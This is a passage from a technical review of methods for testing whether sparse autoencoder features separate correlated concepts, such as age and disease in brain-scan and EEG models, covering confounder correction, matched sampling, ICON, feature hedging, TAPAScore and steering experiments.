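| Disease feature | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Entangled feature | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For the age feature, age alone would produce a correlation with the disease of 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. That leaves 0.05 of the observed 0.40, and dividing by 0.62 gives a partial correlation of 0.08. For the disease feature, age accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.60, and dividing the remaining 0.40 by 0.79 gives 0.50. The last column shows each feature's correlation with age when the disease is held fixed. An evaluator needs both columns because holding age fixed gives similar results for the disease feature and the entangled one.

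Nerrise and colleagues calculate only the correction for age. They use it to label each feature as follows:

1. Compute the feature's partial correlation with the diagnosis, sex, APOE4 (a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's) and five other conditions, such as depression and type 2 diabetes.
2. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, and give the feature the category of the variable with the strongest significant correlation. The categories are Alzheimer's-related, sex-related, genetic and comorbidity.
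3. If no partial correlation is significant but the feature correlates with age, label it "aging".
4. Label everything else "non-specific".

Each feature gets a single label, so an entangled feature looks the same as a separable one. The rules also consider age only when nothing else is significant. In a sample the size of the main dataset (1,974 people), a partial correlation of 0.08 has a p-value below 0.001. The rules could therefore label the age feature in the table as Alzheimer's-related, although its link to age is about eight times as strong. Requiring a minimum effect size, or calculating the last column as well, would prevent this.

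### What the brain-scan study found

The main dataset, ADNI, contains 13,218 scans from these 1,974 people. About 35% of them were cognitively normal, 53% had mild cognitive impairment and 12% had Alzheimer's disease. Nerrise and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 1,536 features on each of the model's 12 layers, using 16 active features per scan. Standard training left only 23 live features at layer 9, so they added a penalty that encourages scans with similar BrainIAC representations to have similar feature scores. The penalty applies to the scores before TopK sets most of them to zero, so it also trains features that would otherwise never change. This raised the count to 161 live features, of which 122 were non-specific, 13 were related to comorbidities and seven to Alzheimer's.

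To check the labels, the researchers predicted which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's (343 did). The seven Alzheimer's features reached an AUROC of 0.720, and the 13 comorbidity features reached 0.507. Nerrise and colleagues take this contrast as confirmation that the method separates the disease from other conditions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the comorbidity features did little worse than 16 live features chosen at random, which scored 0.574 with a standard deviation of 0.064. The result also doesn't show that the Alzheimer's features are not entangled with age, since age, sex and APOE4 alone reached 0.643.

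The 16 most frequently active features scored 0.746, higher than the full activation vector. The full vector scored 0.687 according to the results table but 0.732 according to the introduction, so it's unclear how large the improvement was. All 16 features had a clinical label, although most live features in the dictionary did not.

The researchers also applied the dictionary, without retraining, to 1,266 scans from 690 people in AIBL, an Australian study. The age-corrected correlations with diagnosis agreed well between the two datasets ($r = 0.89$), so the labels are unlikely to be due to chance patterns in ADNI. The agreement doesn't test the age correction, because age and Alzheimer's are correlated in Australia too, and any age effect the correction missed would probably appear in both datasets.

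The paper seems to contradict itself about what happens without the correction. The methods section says that nearly every feature would appear related to Alzheimer's, while the ablation study reports that none was. Both can be true if the ablation treated age as one of the candidate labels. Every feature correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis, so each would have been matched to age instead of Alzheimer's.

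If a feature correlates more strongly with age than with the diagnosis, it still does after correcting each correlation for the other variable. By this measure, all seven Alzheimer's features are more closely related to age than to the disease. This may be partly because a diagnosis is a much coarser variable than age, which limits how strongly any feature can correlate with it. Still, the seven features look more like the entangled feature in the table than the disease feature.

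### What the correction misses

A partial rank correlation removes only the part of an age effect that steadily rises or falls with age. Suppose a study has 100 young, 100 middle-aged and 100 old people, and a disease affects 10, 40 and 10 of them. A feature fires on every middle-aged person and on nobody else. The feature contains no information about the disease beyond what age provides, but neither the feature nor the disease is rank-correlated with age, so the formula subtracts nothing and the partial correlation stays at 0.35.

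The correction also gives one number for all ages, which hides how the link between a sign and the disease changes with age. Severe brain shrinkage is a warning sign at 60 but common at 85. A feature for shrinkage might fire on 60% of patients and 10% of healthy people at age 60, but on 80% of patients and 70% of healthy people at age 85. The partial correlation would mix the strong relationship at 60 with the weak one at 85. If a sign were more common in patients at one age but in healthy people at another, the two effects could cancel out.

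Finally, correcting for a poor measurement of age removes only part of its effect. Suppose a feature depends on age alone and correlates with it at 0.80, which gives it a correlation of 0.40 with the disease. Controlling for exact age would reduce the partial correlation to zero, but controlling for recorded ages that correlate with the true ones at 0.80 would reduce it only to 0.20. Researchers usually know a patient's date of birth, but the same error arises if the feature tracks how old the brain looks, because calendar age is an imperfect measure of that.

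### Comparing people of the same age

Comparing patients with healthy people in the same age band works for age effects of any shape and shows whether the feature behaves differently at different ages. The bands have to be narrow, because patients in a wide band can still be older on average than the healthy people in it. Suppose the share of people with a disease rises steadily from 5% at age 60 to 30% at age 80. In a single band from 60 to 80, the patients are on average 2.9 years older than the healthy people, so an age feature would still predict the disease. In a two-year band in the middle of this range, the difference is about 0.03 years. But narrow bands contain few people. In the EEG example with 1,000 patients, only five of the younger ones had dementia.

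Instead of analysing each band separately, an evaluator can use the bands to build a sample in which a concept no longer correlates with age. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, did this with brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had trained a network to predict people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. They wanted to know whether it relied on other concepts that correlate with age, such as income or blood pressure. For each concept, they took these steps:

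1. Divide people outside the training data into two-year age bands.
2. Draw a test set and a control set with the same number of people from each band.
3. In the test set, balance the concept's categories within every band, and accept the set only if the remaining correlation with age is below 0.03. In the control set, keep the natural correlation.
4. Compare the network's errors. If it uses the concept as a proxy for age, its error should be larger in the test set.

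They selected eight concepts and could build the sets for six. The average difference in error was at most 0.069 years in either direction, and none was significant, so there was no sign that the network relied on any of the six concepts.

The other two concepts were scan date and employment status. The researchers could not balance employment within the youngest age bands, for instance, because those bands contained no retired people. The method therefore fails where the confounding is strongest, and in this case it failed for employment status, which a linear probe had ranked as the most important concept after age.

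As a second check, Rane and colleagues tested all eight concepts for conditional independence. They trained one set of random forests (a flexible prediction method) to predict the network's output from age and the other seven concepts, and another to predict the concept from the same variables. They then checked whether the two sets of errors were correlated. Unlike a partial correlation, which uses straight-line fits, this method can also remove age effects that rise and then fall. They found small but significant dependencies on scan date, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol.

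Both methods also apply to SAE features, although the study examined the network's predictions. With a matched sample, the evaluator would compute the feature's AUROC for the disease. In the conditional test, the evaluator would replace the network's output with the feature's activation.

### Separating the data from the model

Rane and colleagues used these checks to validate ICON, a method that estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts on the list. ICON first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of neurons. Within each combination, it takes the concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, and credits each with only the variance that the earlier ones did not explain. The shares explained by the concepts and by the outcome the model predicts, plus the unexplained share,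 add up to 1.

They tested ICON on skin-cancer classifiers by changing the data and the model separately. To test the effect of the data, they audited a classifier trained on images without the dark ring of a microscope lens, using test images in which the ring occurred more and more often with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe's importance score for the ring rose to as much as 12% of the total, although the classifier had not changed. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. To test the effect of the model, they audited ten classifiers on the same images, after training them on data in which between 0% and 90% of melanoma images had the ring. ICON's score in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43% across these classifiers.

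A probe score that rises with the correlation between two concepts in the test data is not evidence that the model mixes them. The evaluator should repeat the measurement on test sets with different correlations, or on one where the correlation is close to zero.

Changing the training data can show whether a model has learned the wrong concept. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Using ICON, they attributed the final layer mainly to sex, which had a correlation of about 0.23 with binge drinking in the data. If drinkers and non-drinkers, and men and women, were equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time. When the researchers retrained the network on data without this correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An SAE feature that predicts the original network's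 "binge drinker" output would therefore mostly be a feature for sex, however well the SAE worked.

ICON also did better in simulations where the right answer was known. As the correlation between relevant and irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's score for the irrelevant ones rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's rose by a factor of at most 1.2. Partial $R^2$, which is closer to the correction used in the brain-scan study, was also insensitive to the correlation, but in one layer it needed about 5,000 samples to become as accurate as ICON was with a few hundred.

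ICON is less suitable for measuring entanglement. Two correlated concepts share some of the variance they explain, and no calculation can show which of them it belongs to. By convention, ICON assigns this shared variance to the concept with the larger weight, which keeps false alarms low. If a layer represents age and a disease along the same direction, ICON will assign most of the variance to one of them, and the other may seem absent.

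### Patients and scanners as hidden confounders

All these methods require the evaluator to have measured the confounder. Patient identity is difficult to correct for even though every dataset records it. Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise which person a short stretch of EEG came from, using activations from three EEG models on four datasets of 17 to 65 people. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 99.5%. In two of the models, part of the information about identity came from the background shape of the frequency spectrum, which stays fairly stable in each person. Removing that shape from the recordings lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points for these two models, but made almost no difference for the third, REVE.

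The researchers then removed every direction along which people's average activations differ. Linear classifiers could no longer recognise anyone, but a nonlinear one still identified people in REVE with up to 56% accuracy. Removing only linear effects can therefore leave much of a confounder in place.

This kind of removal can't separate identity from a diagnosis that never changes. The difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is a combination of differences between individuals, so removing all differences between individuals removes the diagnosis too. One of the datasets has a single recording from each of 36 people with Alzheimer's and 29 healthy people. Simple classifiers on the models' activations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 to 0.81, but the data alone can't show how much of this comes from the disease rather than from stable personal traits. Lin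 and colleagues conclude that such features need separate evidence that they reflect the disease's physiology.

Accidental correlations are usually weaker in larger samples. A trait unrelated to the disease will typically correlate with it at about 0.25 in either direction among 17 people, but only about 0.02 among 1,974. But if the trait really is more common in people with the disease, a larger sample won't remove the correlation.

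Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. It increased the share of variance due to identity by 10 to 63 percentage points for every model and dataset that Lin and colleagues tested. The share due to the label rose consistently only for the two labels with an established EEG marker. The encoders in Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues' audit were also fine-tuned, although on far more people.

The scanner is easier to deal with than identity because many people are scanned on the same machine. In the brain-scan study, between 11 and 29 features in each layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, most of them in the last three layers. If a hospital with many Alzheimer's patients uses a particular scanner, a feature for that scanner will correlate with the disease, and correcting for age may not remove the correlation. An evaluator can compare people scanned on the same type of machine, or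 correct for age and scanner together, as long as each type has scanned both patients and healthy people.

### Why the cosine between two concepts is ambiguous

The cosine similarity between two concepts' directions doesn't correct for confounders. Even with perfect features, it tends to be high for concepts that usually occur together and negative for concepts that exclude each other. For example, experts identify sleep stage N3 by its slow waves, so the directions for N3 and slow waves should be similar. Nobody can be awake and in stage N2 at the same time, so the directions for wakefulness and N2 should have a negative similarity.

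The same cosine can also have different causes. The earlier example of age and dementia had a similarity of 0.55, although each concept had its own perfectly separable feature. Now suppose that two concepts are independent in the data. Each has a feature of its own, and both also activate a third feature 1.1 times as strongly. The directions are then $(1, 0, 1.1)$ and $(0, 1, 1.1)$, and their cosine similarity is

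$$\frac{1.1^2}{1 + 1.1^2} \approx 0.55 .$$

The cosine is the same here even though the overlap is real. We also can't tell from the cosine whether the third feature reflects an overlap in the model or an SAE error.

To check whether two directions overlap only because their labels are correlated, the evaluator should first compute each direction while holding the other label fixed. The dementia direction then comes from comparing older patients with and without dementia, and the age direction from comparing older and younger patients without dementia. Computed this way, the similarity between the two directions falls from 0.55 to zero. If some overlap remains, the evaluator can repeat the calculation on the original activations. An overlap that appears only in the SAE features suggests that the SAE introduced it.

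Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes need another control, because unrelated directions have smaller cosines when there are more features. The average absolute cosine between two random directions is 0.07 with 128 features and 0.01 with 8,192. If the similarity between concepts falls as the dictionary widens, some of the fall could therefore come from the larger number of features rather than better separation.

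### How an SAE mixes correlated concepts

An SAE can create entanglement even when the activations represent every concept separately. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial activations made from five properties. Each property has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and is present in 40% of inputs, so inputs have two properties on average. Property 0 is correlated with each of the other four, which are correlated with one another only through property 0.

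An SAE with an average of two active features per input learned all five properties exactly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution. The features for properties 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of property 0, but no component of one another. When the researchers made the correlations with property 0 negative, the four features acquired a negative component of it instead.

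A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that property 1 always has a feature and property 0 never does. The SAE can still reconstruct some of property 0 by adding a component $c$ of its direction to the feature for property 1. The reconstruction error is smallest when

$$c = P(\text{0 present} \mid \text{1 present}) - P(\text{0 present} \mid \text{1 absent}),$$

if the baseline $b$ can also adjust. If property 0 is present in 60% of the inputs with property 1 and 30% of those without it, the best value of $c$ is 0.30. If the percentages are the other way round, it is −0.30, and if they are equal, it is zero.

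This is the feature hedging that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in dictionaries that are too narrow. When the limit on active features is too low, the dictionary has a feature for property 0 but sometimes can't activate it, so the same pressure applies more weakly. In a medical SAE, a feature for dementia would gain a positive component of old age and a negative component of youth.

A larger simulation had 50 properties, of which 11 were present on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 5, 11 and 18 active features, and only the one with 11 learned the right features. With 18, many features were still correct, but with 5, every feature was affected. The SAE with 5 nevertheless had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary did when limited to 5 active features (4.88). Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity can therefore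 favor a more entangled one.

The number of active features at the start of training also matters. An SAE that started with 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started with 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

With a real model, nobody knows the correct number in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the features' decoder directions are to one another:

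$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. Features that share components of the same properties point in more similar directions, which raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the simulation, it was lowest at the correct number of active features.

For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. Probes that use only a few features also performed best with around 200 active features. Many public SAEs for language models have fewer than 100, so they may mix correlated concepts just because too few features are active.

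The measure needs no labels, so it is useful for medical models with few annotations. But its curve was nearly flat over a wide range for one of the Gemma layers, so it is more useful for detecting a setting that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. The measure alone also can't show whether an overlap comes from the SAE, because the model's own directions may not be at right angles. Comparing several SAEs trained on the same layer helps, since the model's directions are the same for all of them.

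The brain-scan SAEs may well have this problem. With 23 or even 161 live features, the dictionary is probably too narrow to give every property of a brain scan its own feature, and age is correlated with many of these properties. Hedging could help explain why every feature correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis, although BrainIAC might also represent age in many directions at once. A comparison with a wider dictionary would help decide between these explanations. Nerrise and colleagues trained a dictionary with 1,404 live features, but they report how well it predicts Alzheimer's (an AUROC of 0.735) rather than how much its features overlap with age.

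## Testing separation by intervention

The tests so far compare feature activations with labels on unedited inputs. They can show that one feature tracks age and another tracks abnormality, but not how changing the age feature would affect abnormality. To find that out, the evaluator has to change the age feature and measure the effect.

### Why association is not enough

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which are equal on every recording in the data. A later part of the model turns them into a score for abnormality, which could be $x$, $y$ or $2x - y$. All three formulas give the same score on every recording, so no correlation or probe can distinguish them. Now suppose an SAE feature contributes only to $x$, and the evaluator lowers the feature enough to reduce $x$ by 1. The score falls by 1, 0 or 2, depending on the formula.

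In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Unedited inputs show only how a model's output responds to the kinds of variation they contain. If an edit moves the activations in some other direction, and nothing else is known about the response, the data don't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect. The same applies to an off-target effect, since a score for age could depend on $x$ and $y$ in just as many ways.

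A researcher with access to the model can run the edit, or estimate its effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation vector. Guo and colleagues' estimate is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the edit makes to it, $F$ is the model's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. They tested this on four combinations of language model and SAE by setting single features to zero. When the output changed, the gradient had predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe probably often predicted no change at all. It read only the last token of the prompt, and many features fire only on earlier ones.

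In one example, the language model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first in an association test hardly changed this probability, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after their main analysis, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The theorem may also apply less strongly to larger samples, because the study's evaluation groups had at most 11 prompts, which can vary along at most ten directions, and almost any edit falls outside those directions.

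An evaluator can change either the input or the features. Changing the input tests whether a feature responds to the concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it. Changing the features tests what the model loses or gains. A feature can do well on one test and badly on the other. The penguin feature from the photograph example would respond correctly if someone edited a penguin out of a picture, but switching it off also removes the concept "bird".

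### Image pairs that differ in one concept

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs to test features by changing the input. In synCUB, the two images show the same bird with one attribute changed, such as a solid breast pattern that becomes spotted. They gave an image-editing model, Flux2, the original photograph and a second one showing the desired attribute, and told it to keep the bird's identity, its pose and the background. In synCOCO, Flux2 removed one kind of object from an everyday scene. The researchers didn't add objects, because a car, for example, can't plausibly replace a table in a dining room.

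They checked the edits with image classifiers trained on the original datasets. If a classifier got the changed label wrong in either image, people inspected the pair. The classifiers weren't very accurate (on unedited bird photographs, the F1 over all labels was 0.58), so people also inspected many good edits.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | One attribute replaces another | One kind of object removed |
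| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Concepts covered | 43 attributes | 79 objects |
| Who checked the final pairs | People checked only the flagged ones | People checked all of them |

Human reviewers rejected 36% of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still visible. For synCUB, the researchers later reviewed a sample without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, and rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs and 20.7% of the flagged ones. They estimated the remaining error among unflagged pairs at roughly 10%. The error for the whole dataset is probably a little higher, because the original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs.

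### How TAPAScore works

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the features matched to a concept respond when that concept changes. For each pair, let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires on the original image and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat{z}_i$ be the same for the edited image. If $I_{\text{add}}$ is the group of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the group matched to the one it removes, then

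$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i .$$

The maximum is 1 if any feature in the group fires, so each $\delta$ is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the difference between the averages over all pairs:

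$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into spotted ones. The "spotted" group fires on 10 of the original images and 60 of the edited ones, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.50. The "solid" group fires on 80 of the originals and 50 of the edited images, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.80 out of a possible 2. For synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero, so the highest possible score is 1.

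### Where matching and response disagree

Klotz and colleagues compared TAPAScore with the matching score for the same dictionaries. On birds, with CLIP as the image encoder, the two scores rose and fell together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Large TopK dictionaries therefore contained features that tracked an attribute well in real photographs but often didn't respond when that attribute changed.

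One plausible reason is that a bird's attributes depend largely on its species. A large dictionary has room for features that detect particular species, and a few of these could together match "spotted breast" quite well. But they wouldn't respond to an edit that changes only the breast. *Klotz and colleagues* don't test this explanation, but an evaluator could by scoring the match within each species.

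In everyday scenes, TAPAScore fell beyond about 512 to 1,024 features for BatchTopK and TopK, but their matching scores did not. For JumpReLU, TAPAScore fell only at 4,096 features. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall. Across all the dictionaries tested on scenes, TAPAScore had almost no correlation with the matching score for groups of features and correlated negatively with the score for single features. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the declines at large sizes were much milder, so the best dictionary size depends on the encoder as well as the SAE.

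TAPAScore does not penalize features that also respond to other concepts, so a feature for both "spotted breast" and "spotted wing" would get full credit for responding to a breast edit. The researchers therefore also took the attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone and measured how often their matched groups switched on or off. The average was 0.21 for synCUB and 0.12 for synCOCO, which they describe as low. But 0.21 means that about one in five unrelated groups changed with each edit. With 312 attributes, that would be about 65 groups per image. Some of these changes may come from small differences that Flux2 introduced across the whole picture. Using Flux2 to reproduce the image without changing any attribute would show how many.

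### Comparing edits of equal size

A larger edit usually causes a larger response, whatever concept it targets. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured this effect in EEG models, where the size of an edit is easy to calculate. They removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from recordings and measured how much the firing rates of SAE features changed on average. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. They tested 27 combinations of three models, three depths in each model, and three datasets. Two of the models were EEG models, and the third was an image model that received the recordings as pictures.

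Removing alpha had the larger effect in all 27, by a factor of 7.33 on average. But removing alpha also distorted the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the control band, depending on the dataset, because EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies. The larger effect is therefore not strong evidence that the features are sensitive to alpha.

To make the edits equal, the researchers mixed the more strongly edited signal with the original:

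$$x_{\text{mixed}} = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_{\text{edited}} .$$

If removing alpha distorts a recording eight times as much as removing the control band, $\lambda = 1/8$ makes the two distortions equal. After this correction, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations were still above 1. All nine REVE combinations were above 1, with an average of 1.81. The image model averaged 1.02, so it was hardly more sensitive to alpha than to the control.

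Even the remaining difference depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the responses to the full edits by the spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, which would make the features *less* sensitive to alpha. Their measure also averages over the whole dictionary, so it can't show that any single feature represents alpha. One of the three test sets contained only two people, and another contained only four.

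The same control would be useful for images. Removing a bus changes far more of a picture than removing a cup, so an evaluator should compare a feature's response to each removal with its response to another edit of similar size. Matching edits by size requires only a measure of how much the input changed, not labels.

### Steering EEG features step by step

Changing the features themselves is called steering. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used it to test whether they could remove one clinical concept from an EEG model's activations without removing another. They used abnormality as the off-target concept for every target except abnormality itself, for which they used age. The procedure has six steps:

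1. Rank each feature $i$ by $|v_C \cdot w_i|$, where $v_C$ is the direction of a linear classifier for the target concept and $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction.
2. Choose the group towards which to steer, such as normal recordings, and calculate each feature's average activation in that group.
3. Take the top fraction $f$ of the ranking and clamp those features to the averages, whatever the recording. Decode the result back into an activation vector.
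4. Read both concepts from the decoded vector with two linear probes. Train the probes once, before any clamping, and don't retrain them.
5. Increase $f$ from 0 to 1 and calculate the area between the two AUROC curves:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{off-target}}(f) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\, df .$$

6. Repeat the clamping with the features in random order and subtract the average area. The result is the *excess selectivity*.

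The table shows invented results for age as the target and abnormality as the off-target concept.

| Share of features clamped | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Mean over the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for abnormality | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.825 |
| AUROC for age | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

The area between the curves is 0.825 − 0.725 = 0.10. If clamping in random order gives an area of 0.02, the excess selectivity is 0.08. Both curves end at 0.50 because clamping every feature makes all recordings look the same. The score therefore measures how much sooner clamping removes the target concept than the off-target one.

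The random order corrects for concepts that start at different levels. If the probe for abnormality starts at 0.95 and the one for sex at 0.65, the area between their curves is positive even if the clamping isn't selective. Clamping features in random order leaves a similar area, so subtracting it removes most of the effect of the different starting levels.

### What a value near zero means

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues interpret an excess selectivity near zero as a "wrecking ball", an intervention that destroys both concepts together. But the same value can arise when clamping has little effect on either concept. If both probes start at an AUROC of 0.90 and fall linearly to 0.50 by the time a quarter of the features are clamped, the area between their curves is zero and each has a mean AUROC of 0.55. If both instead stay at 0.90 until three quarters of the features are clamped, then fall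 linearly to 0.50, the area is still zero but the means are 0.85. This could happen if the dictionary stored both concepts redundantly, so that the remaining features could replace the clamped ones. A concept that the model hardly encodes also gives a value near zero, because its probe starts close to chance and can't fall much further.

An evaluator should therefore publish both curves, or at least both mean AUROCs, with the excess selectivity. A decline in both curves doesn't always mean that features are entangled, because the labels may be correlated. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, abnormality alone predicts age group with an AUROC of 0.60. If a probe for age relies partly on signs of abnormality, removing those signs will lower its AUROC even if no feature mixes the two concepts. Measuring the age probe's AUROC only on normal recordings would avoid this.

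### Results by encoder and layer

The researchers distinguish concepts that are encoded and steerable, encoded but not steerable, and weakly encoded (a probe's AUROC below 0.7 before any clamping). They give these examples:

| Encoder and layer | Target concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Age, abnormality | Encoded and steerable |
| LaBraM, layer 12 | Anti-seizure medication | Encoded and steerable |
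| REVE, all representative layers | Abnormality | Encoded but not steerable |
| LaBraM, layer 4 | Age | Collapses together with abnormality |
| SleepFM, layer 1 | Psychiatric medication | Collapses together with abnormality |
| All three encoders | Sex | Weakly encoded |

Age and abnormality can thus be separated in the later layers of SleepFM, although one might expect the two labels to be correlated. In LaBraM's fourth layer, removing age also removed abnormality. REVE's value near zero is harder to interpret. It may reflect features that have little effect on either concept, since Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues don't list REVE among their examples of joint collapse.

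All three encoders were fine-tuned on abnormality, which matters even more here than for the feature counts because every test used abnormality as either the target or the off-target concept. Fine-tuning may have spread information about abnormality through the activations, so that almost any edit would damage it. Repeating the test on the encoders before fine-tuning would help show whether the entanglement came from pretraining. "Steerable" also means only that the intervention left one other concept intact, so an edit that removes age but not abnormality could still remove sex or medication.

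In one example, the researchers took an abnormal recording and clamped features in SleepFM's second layer to their averages for normal recordings. They then turned the steered activations back into a frequency spectrum. The excess slow activity decreased and the missing alpha peak returned. After they had clamped 164 of the 1,024 features, the spectrum lay within the range for normal recordings. The change is what a doctor would expect, but some of it follows from the method, because clamping to normal averages pulls any recording towards the average normal spectrum. It is more informative that clamping about a sixth of the features was enough.

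The researchers chose their dictionaries by counting separable features, but they warn that clamping such features can still damage other concepts.

### Independence and selectivity in language models

Mueller and colleagues found the same problem in their generated sentences, where they knew every label and could break the correlations between them. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", they took the feature whose activation correlated most with it. They set this feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. (Log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the value.)

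Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when they steer the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ji}|}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ij}|},$$

where the sums leave out $i$ itself and the other values of the same concept. For "science", for example, they leave out all four domains. Independence is high if only the science feature changes science. Selectivity is high if the science feature changes only science. Because the target's own effect isn't part of the sum, both scores can exceed 1.

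The table gives the average scores, with the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data set to 0.1 or 0.9.

| SAE type | Correlation | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
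| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

If a feature has a selectivity of 0.29, its effects on the other concepts add up to about 3.4 times its effect on the target. This total can make the side effects look larger than they are because it covers many values. For "science", it covers seven (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so the average off-target effect is about half as large as the effect on science. The total also counts some changes more than once. If the science feature makes a sentence more positive, the rise in "positive" and the fall in "negative" both add to the total.

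Still, steering is far from clean when off-target effects are half as large as the intended one. Some features did much better, with the best selectivity (1.29) and the best independence (1.67) both coming from SSAEs. A high correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower the scores. For TopK SAEs, it lowered average selectivity and independence in Pythia but raised both in Gemma. Off-target effects were widespread even at a correlation of 0.1, so correlated training data can't be their main cause.

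Steering one feature usually changed its target concept and several others too. The researchers had expected that steering might fail to change the target but would leave other concepts alone, because disentanglement was high and completeness was low. The strength of the steering may have contributed. Five times the maximum is far outside the range the model normally encounters, and based on Guo and colleagues' argument, associations in ordinary data are likely a poor guide there.

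### Side effects that add up

Off-target effects could arise because features interact, so that steering one changes what another does. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered pairs of features, first separately and then together. If the features don't interact, the effect of steering both should equal the sum of the separate effects:

$$S_{\{i,j\}\to i} = S_{ii} + S_{ji} .$$

Here $S_{\{i,j\}\to i}$ is the change in value $i$ when both features are steered. Across five steering strengths, the sums predicted the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00 for every type of SAE.

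Two features can entangle concepts even if their effects are additive, with no interaction between them. Suppose the science feature raises the science score by 2 and the positive-sentiment score by 1, while the positive-sentiment feature raises sentiment by 3 and science by 0.5. Steering both raises science by 2.5 and sentiment by 4, the sums of their separate effects, but each feature still changes both concepts.

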